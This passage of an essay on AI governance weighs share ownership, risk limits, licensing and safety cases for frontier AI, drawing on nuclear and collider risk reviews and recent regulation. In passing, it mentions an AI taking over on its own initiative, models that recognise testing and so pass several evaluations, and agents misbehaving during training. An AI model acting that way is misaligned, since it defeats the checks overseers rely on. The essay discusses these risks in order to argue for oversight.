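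He accepts that his model doesn't specifically address an AI that tries to take over on its own initiative, beyond giving two parties a chance to stop its development. He intends the model for the years before superintelligence and presents it as an option to compare with others rather than one he is sure of.

### Votes that follow wealth

One objection to selling control is that poor people can't buy much of it. The richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth but make up only 1% of the people exposed to the risk.

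Bostrom answers that ownership of a national project would be even less equal worldwide than ownership of company shares. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. The coefficient for an American project in which every American has an equal stake and every foreigner has none would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96, because Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population.

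This is a fair reply to anyone who wants nationalisation for the sake of equality, but a Kenyan farmer with no savings would have no stake under either plan. Bostrom hopes that charities, pension funds and governments would buy shares on behalf of people like him. Taxes on the companies' profits could also pay for public services, though by default the host country would collect most of them.

Widely held shares could in principle make a developer careful. In the main example, an average person accepts a p of up to 7.7%, the same limit as society's. If she also made $10,000 on her shares, her limit would rise only to 8.3%. A company controlled by such people would therefore accept about as much risk as society would.

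But owning most of a company's shares doesn't necessarily mean controlling it. Bostrom's example has three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and the founders might hold some of the 1,000-vote shares. If the founders held 1% of all shares, each with 1,000 votes, and every other share had one vote, they would have 91% of the votes. They could then choose a much higher p than the millions of people who owned the other 99% would want.

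### Investors who gain from speed

Bostrom wants politicians and other influential people around the world to invest so that they have a reason to oppose confiscation, but their investments would also give them a reason to oppose a pause. If a six-month delay cut the value of a $1 trillion developer by 5%, its shareholders would lose $50 billion, and any legislator with shares would lose money by voting for the delay. Protecting investors from confiscation in this way could therefore weaken the government's veto.

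In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, the computer scientist Wei Dai raised the related objection that Bostrom's plan would reward founders and early investors for making the world more dangerous. He had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, because he did not want to contribute to existential risk. By August 2025, the company was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. Another participant warned that anyone who invests in a developer will have a financial reason not to criticise it or support rules that lower its value.

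Bostrom replies that people invested under the existing rules and that governments shouldn't confiscate their gains afterwards. He would allow higher taxes on enormous fortunes, for example an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion. This would reduce inequality, but it would hardly change investors' incentive to rush, since they would still keep most of the profit.

However, foreign investment might calm the race between countries. In the earlier example based on Tan's model, launching first is worth 5 more on average than letting the rival launch, because the winner has an even chance of receiving 10. If each developer owned a fifth of the other, a successful launch would give the winner 8 and the loser 2, so the difference would fall to 3. Each developer would still launch first if it was certain the other was about to, but it would take less to persuade either to wait.

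## Who can forbid a bet: permits, risk limits and outside checks

Someone other than a developer's owner can have the power to stop it. The US government doesn't own Boeing, but Boeing can't sell a new airliner until a federal agency certifies it. Public ownership doesn't guarantee that anyone outside a project can stop it. On two public projects, scientists had to judge whether their own work might destroy the world, and a small group settled the question for everyone.

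### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Scientists on the American atomic bomb project worried that an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing heat that could spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the case against this in a report of August 1946, a year after the first test. The reaction can spread only if it produces energy faster than the hot air radiates it away. They deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts and still found that the losses exceeded the gains. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but added that their argument was complex, lacked a satisfactory experimental basis and needed further work.

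The report gave no probability, as the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). A figure appeared in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. He reportedly told her he had decided not to go ahead if the chance of a global catastrophe was above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that figure. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton probably made it up "off the top of his head", and that it was far too large.

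About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant about 7,000 expected deaths. No public body chose that limit, and hardly anyone outside the project could have objected to it, because the work was secret. The people judging the danger also believed they were in a race. Nautilus reports that Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory, felt they had to press ahead in case Germany built a bomb first. They seem to have been right about the air, but nobody independent could have stopped them if they had been wrong.

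### Whether a collider could destroy the Earth

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, smashed atomic nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Before it started up in 2000, some people feared that it might create a dangerous strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that would turn every nucleus it absorbed into more of the same until it had consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists, one for Brookhaven and one at CERN, reviewed the danger.

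Both had theoretical reasons to think that this could not happen. They also had evidence from nature, since cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. From such evidence they calculated upper bounds on the risk, the highest values it could not rule out. Kent multiplied these bounds by the 6 billion people then alive.

| Review and assumptions | Upper bound for ten years of running | Average deaths at that bound |
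|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven group, least cautious | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| CERN group, main result | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| CERN group, slow destruction of the Earth | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Brookhaven group, most cautious | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

The true risk could be zero under all these bounds, but both groups had at first presented the bounds as reassuring in themselves. The Brookhaven group's first version gave a bound of about 1 in 10,000, which the group said left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent answers that a bound is reassuring on its own only if people would still go ahead knowing that the risk was exactly that high. He thinks the government would never have allowed an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The leader of the CERN group called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

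The Brookhaven group withdrew its reassuring remarks after Kent criticised them, and said it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. By then, as Kent understands it, the US government had authorised the collider, partly based on the first version of the group's assessment. He knows of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek permission again.

Kent suggests a much stricter limit. British rules on burying nuclear waste aim for a risk below 1 in a million a year, for accidents that would typically kill about five people. Human extinction would kill roughly a billion times as many, so he divides the limit by a billion and gets 1 in 1,000 trillion a year. If future generations count, he would divide the limit by another 10 million.

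One objection is that this ignores the benefits of the research. Kent partly accepts this, but replies that the reviewers had called the risk negligible, and a benefit can justify a risk without making it negligible. Others proposed an "asteroid test", which would allow any risk of extinction smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 1 in a billion a year. Kent compares this to an industry that kills 10,000 people a year and defends itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes.

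Kent's limit is debatable, but his complaint about who set the limits is harder to answer. Physicists and administrators set the standard after the machine was built, and the laboratory had chosen the physicists. He wants people to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposes a risky experiment, and to include experts with no stake in it.

### What a numerical limit requires

Regulators of other dangerous technologies publish risk limits in advance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives two examples. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". In aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour.

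Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed a limit for AI based on the risk of extinction he thinks people would accept. In testimony, he suggested about 1 in 100 million a year, according to PC Gamer, which is an average of 80 deaths a year with 8 billion people alive. Kent would consider this far too lax, but Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% risk within a decade is roughly 1% a year, or a million times Russell's limit.

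Russell's limit is also far below the 7.7% risk that society would accept in the main example, because that figure was calculated by weighing the danger against an enormous prize. A fixed limit stays the same however large the prize is. It protects people who have not agreed to the bet, but people who need the cure may die as a result. Legislators who set a limit are therefore choosing between the interests of Ruth, who is ill, and Daniel, who is young and healthy, and they should say so openly.

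They would also have to decide what the limit covers. If Russell's figure of 1 in 100 million applies to all AI combined and developers release 50 frontier models a year, each model can carry a risk of only 1 in 5 billion. If the figure applies to each model separately, the total allowed risk is 50 times what he proposed.

Instead, AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. For example, a company might tighten its security once a model can give "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that such phrases identify real dangers but are too vague to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's policy 7% on setting a risk tolerance because it never explicitly stated one.

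Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that developers choose different baselines. If the baseline is what rivals have already released, the permitted danger can grow without anyone breaking a rule. For example, if each new model may be at most 10% more dangerous than the last, the limit after ten models is 2.6 times the original.

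### When the estimate is less reliable than the limit

A limit of 1 in 100 million is useful only if someone can tell whether a system meets it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explain the difficulty in *Probing the Improbable*. A report that puts a risk at one in a billion gives the risk on the assumption that its argument is sound. The full risk has two parts:

p = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is wrong × chance that it is wrong).

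Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is also 1 in 1,000. Then

p = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001,

which is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

The result depends heavily on how dangerous the project would be if the argument failed, which is usually the number people know least about.

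| Chance of disaster if the argument is wrong | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |

To meet Russell's limit, it would have to be below about 1 in 110,000.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all checked papers as closely as the leading journals do. The CERN group's main argument about strangelets had around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 3 in 1,000 chance of an error somewhere in the argument.

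Experts have also made mistakes of this kind when the stakes were high. In 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument for its safety. The argument relied on the Earth's survival, which is weaker evidence than it appears because nobody would be around to observe a destroyed planet. They repaired the argument and still found the risk tiny.

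The best remedy is several independent arguments. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million. The overall risk in the example then falls to about 1 in 500 million, which meets Russell's limit. A safety analysis of CERN's Large Hadron Collider used this approach to show that the machine would not create a dangerous black hole. It argued that such a black hole would evaporate, that one that didn't would be unlikely to lose its electric charge, and that a stable, neutral one that could quickly consume the Earth would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

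Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote that analysis, later spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability that low.

AI developers are in a much weaker position than the physicists. They have no accepted theory of how a very capable model will behave. Their safety arguments also often share the same weakness, because a model that recognises when it is being tested can pass several different tests. If there is a 10% chance that a developer's safety argument is wrong, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is, p is at least 0.1%. For now, Russell's limit would therefore effectively ban any system that could plausibly cause a catastrophe.

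This reasoning lets a regulator ignore imaginary dangers and still refuse a system when experts have described how it could cause a catastrophe and nobody can rule that out. Critics may object that it would forbid almost everything, since nobody can prove that any act is perfectly safe. Ord and colleagues reply that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny.

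### Licences and safety cases

A licence turns a risk limit into a decision. The law forbids an activity until a regulator permits it, and the applicant must show that it is safe enough. In some industries, the applicant does this with a safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. For a frontier model, the process could work like this:

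1. The legislature or regulator sets the limit and says which systems need a licence.
2. The developer submits a safety case that lists the ways the system could cause a catastrophe and explains why each is unlikely enough.
3. Independent assessors test the system and look for flaws in the argument.
4. The regulator grants the licence, grants it with conditions or refuses it.
5. After a refusal, the developer can make the system safer and apply again, or ask a court to review the decision, but cannot go ahead in the meantime.

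In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent proposed something like the third step for the collider, with one team making the case for safety and another playing devil's advocate. The second team is useful because people who want a project to proceed tend to stop looking for errors once they have the answer they hoped for.

The most important feature of a licence is who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the risk limit is 1 in 10,000, and the evidence about a model is consistent with a risk between 1 in a million and 1 in 100. The developer can release the model if the government has to prove that the risk is above the limit, but not if the developer has to prove that it is below. Russell told US senators that the burden should be on developers. According to Koch, he wants them to show that the risk of losing control is below a defined limit before they deploy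 a system.

The stage at which a developer must apply for permission also matters. A regulator that refuses a release leaves the finished model inside the company, where thieves might steal it or it might cause harm, as OpenAI's agents did. Requiring a licence before training would prevent this, but the regulator would have to judge a model that did not yet exist. The safest arrangement would require separate permission to train a model, to use it internally and to release it. Each step would delay the benefits as well as the danger.

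Nobody has tested such a system on frontier AI. In the AI Futures Project scenario that Gan uses, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, which lowers p from 75% to about 40%. Those figures are the forecasters' judgements, but they suggest that even people who favour licences don't expect them to remove most of the danger.

### Who can refuse now

The European Commission has the clearest legal power to stop a frontier model. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with revenue of $50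 billion would pay at most $1.5 billion.

Developers don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model, so this is not a licence. The Commission has to find a problem and act on it. It can also withdraw a model only within Europe, so it can't halt a training run in California.

American states have less power. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will take effect in January 2027. Both require developers to disclose information about their most capable models, but neither lets a regulator halt deployment, according to Just Security. Illinois has since adopted its own law.

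The federal government relies mainly on cooperation. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). This access is voluntary (Quartz, 2026). Days later, the government used export controls to cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), the United States can now stop a frontier model from spreading but has not settled who should make that decision, on what evidence, or how the public will know it was justified.

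In the White House Accord of September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of safety controls and audits, but the accord doesn't answer those questions. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Gan notes that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. A company can still release a model that an auditor objects to, though it would have to explain itself if the objection became public.

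Anthropic has asked for stronger rules. Anthropic (2026) published a framework in June under which the government could block dangerous models. Developers would have to test their models, publish summaries of the results, submit to independent evaluation and issue regular risk reports, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The government could block a release if it found, "in light of third-party assessment", that a model presented unacceptable risks. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* lists the four areas to which Amodei would confine this power:

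- biological weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control over AI systems
- the automation of AI research

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs in an essay and wrote that a model's release should be "blocked or reversed" if the model doesn't meet high standards.

The June proposal concerned deployment. By the end of November, Amodei also wanted regulators to be able to block training, which would let them act before a dangerous model exists. Regulators would still need a definition of "unacceptable". With a limit of 1%, a regulator might approve a model that it would have to refuse under Russell's limit. A government also bears more of the burden of proof if it can block a model only after an assessment finds it dangerous than if it issues licences.

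### Checks inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's. These evaluators could notice dangers that a review before release would miss, such as agents misbehaving during training. They could also compare what a company tells the public with what its staff believe.

But access doesn't give evaluators the power to stop a project. If they find a serious danger, they can warn the managers, who may decide to continue. Evaluators also have a reason to be lenient if the company can replace them. The promise of access would do more good if they could report directly to a regulator, publish their conclusions and keep their jobs when the company disliked those conclusions.

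Anthropic also has an internal check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect a majority of the company's directors. Since directors can dismiss a chief executive, the trust could indirectly stop a dangerous project, even one that would make the shareholders rich. This deals with one cause of excessive risk-taking, because the trustees have no financial stake in the company and gain nothing from a higher share price.

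The trust is still a weak safeguard for everyone else. The trustees choose directors but don't approve individual models, and they depend on the company for information. By Anthropic's account, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. The trust already existed in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The trustees may have had good reasons to accept that change, but the public had no way to question them.

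Formal power may also fail in a crisis. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A regulator can enforce a refusal in court, even if all of a company's employees and investors want to go ahead. The trust also has no power over Anthropic's rivals, and nobody outside Anthropic chose the trustees.

### Capture, ignorance and flight

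Opponents of licensing fear that the regulator will come to serve the industry it oversees. Large developers could offer its staff better-paid jobs and help to write rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Officials could also punish a company they dislike by refusing it a licence. One judge found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic in a similar way. This risk is why Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism.

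Some designs reduce these dangers. A legislature can set the limit, so that the regulator can't quietly relax it for a favoured company. Different people can estimate the risk, as Kent recommends, and the regulator can publish its reasons so that a court can review them. Private control also creates conflicts of interest, because a developer without a regulator decides whether its own bet is acceptable.

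Another objection is that officials know too little about frontier AI to judge it. Requiring developers to show that their models are safe reduces this problem, because officials then need only find a serious gap in the safety case. To prove a model dangerous, they would need to understand it better than its makers do. Officials still need skilled assessors and enough time. Axios quotes a suggestion to examine the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter, which would be more useful than a hurried check before each release.

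A regulator who knows too little may also refuse a safe and valuable model. This would be a strong objection to requiring licenses for every medical or office tool, because mistakes with those are usually small and reversible. But for a bet that could end humanity, a wrong approval could do permanent harm, while a wrong refusal causes a delay that a later decision can end, although people like Ruth may die in the meantime.

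Companies might also move to a country with weaker rules, which could defeat the purpose of a licence. Suppose five developers are equally likely to build the decisive system, each carries a 20% risk without a licence, and licensing would lower that to 5%.

| What happens | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|
| No licences | 20% |
| All five need a licence | 5% |
| One moves abroad and avoids it | 8% |
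| The one that moves also doubles its chance of winning, to 40% | 11% |
| The same, and it takes so little care that its risk rises to 50% | 23% |

Licensing in one country still helps in most of these cases. It backfires only if the developer that escapes licensing becomes both much more likely to win and much more dangerous.

Moving is also harder than registering a new head office, because a company needs huge data centres, scarce chips, electricity and staff who are willing to emigrate. Countries can also close their markets to developers that avoid their rules, as the European Commission can for the EU. None of this would stop a rival that already has its own chips, engineers and customers, as China's developers largely do. To bind them, the Chinese government would have to adopt a similar limit, and each country would need a way to check that the other was enforcing its limit.

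Governments may not act until there is a disaster. Russell told NDTV that the head of one AI company had privately described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because it would make governments regulate. Russell wants governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each kind of harm before such a disaster happens.
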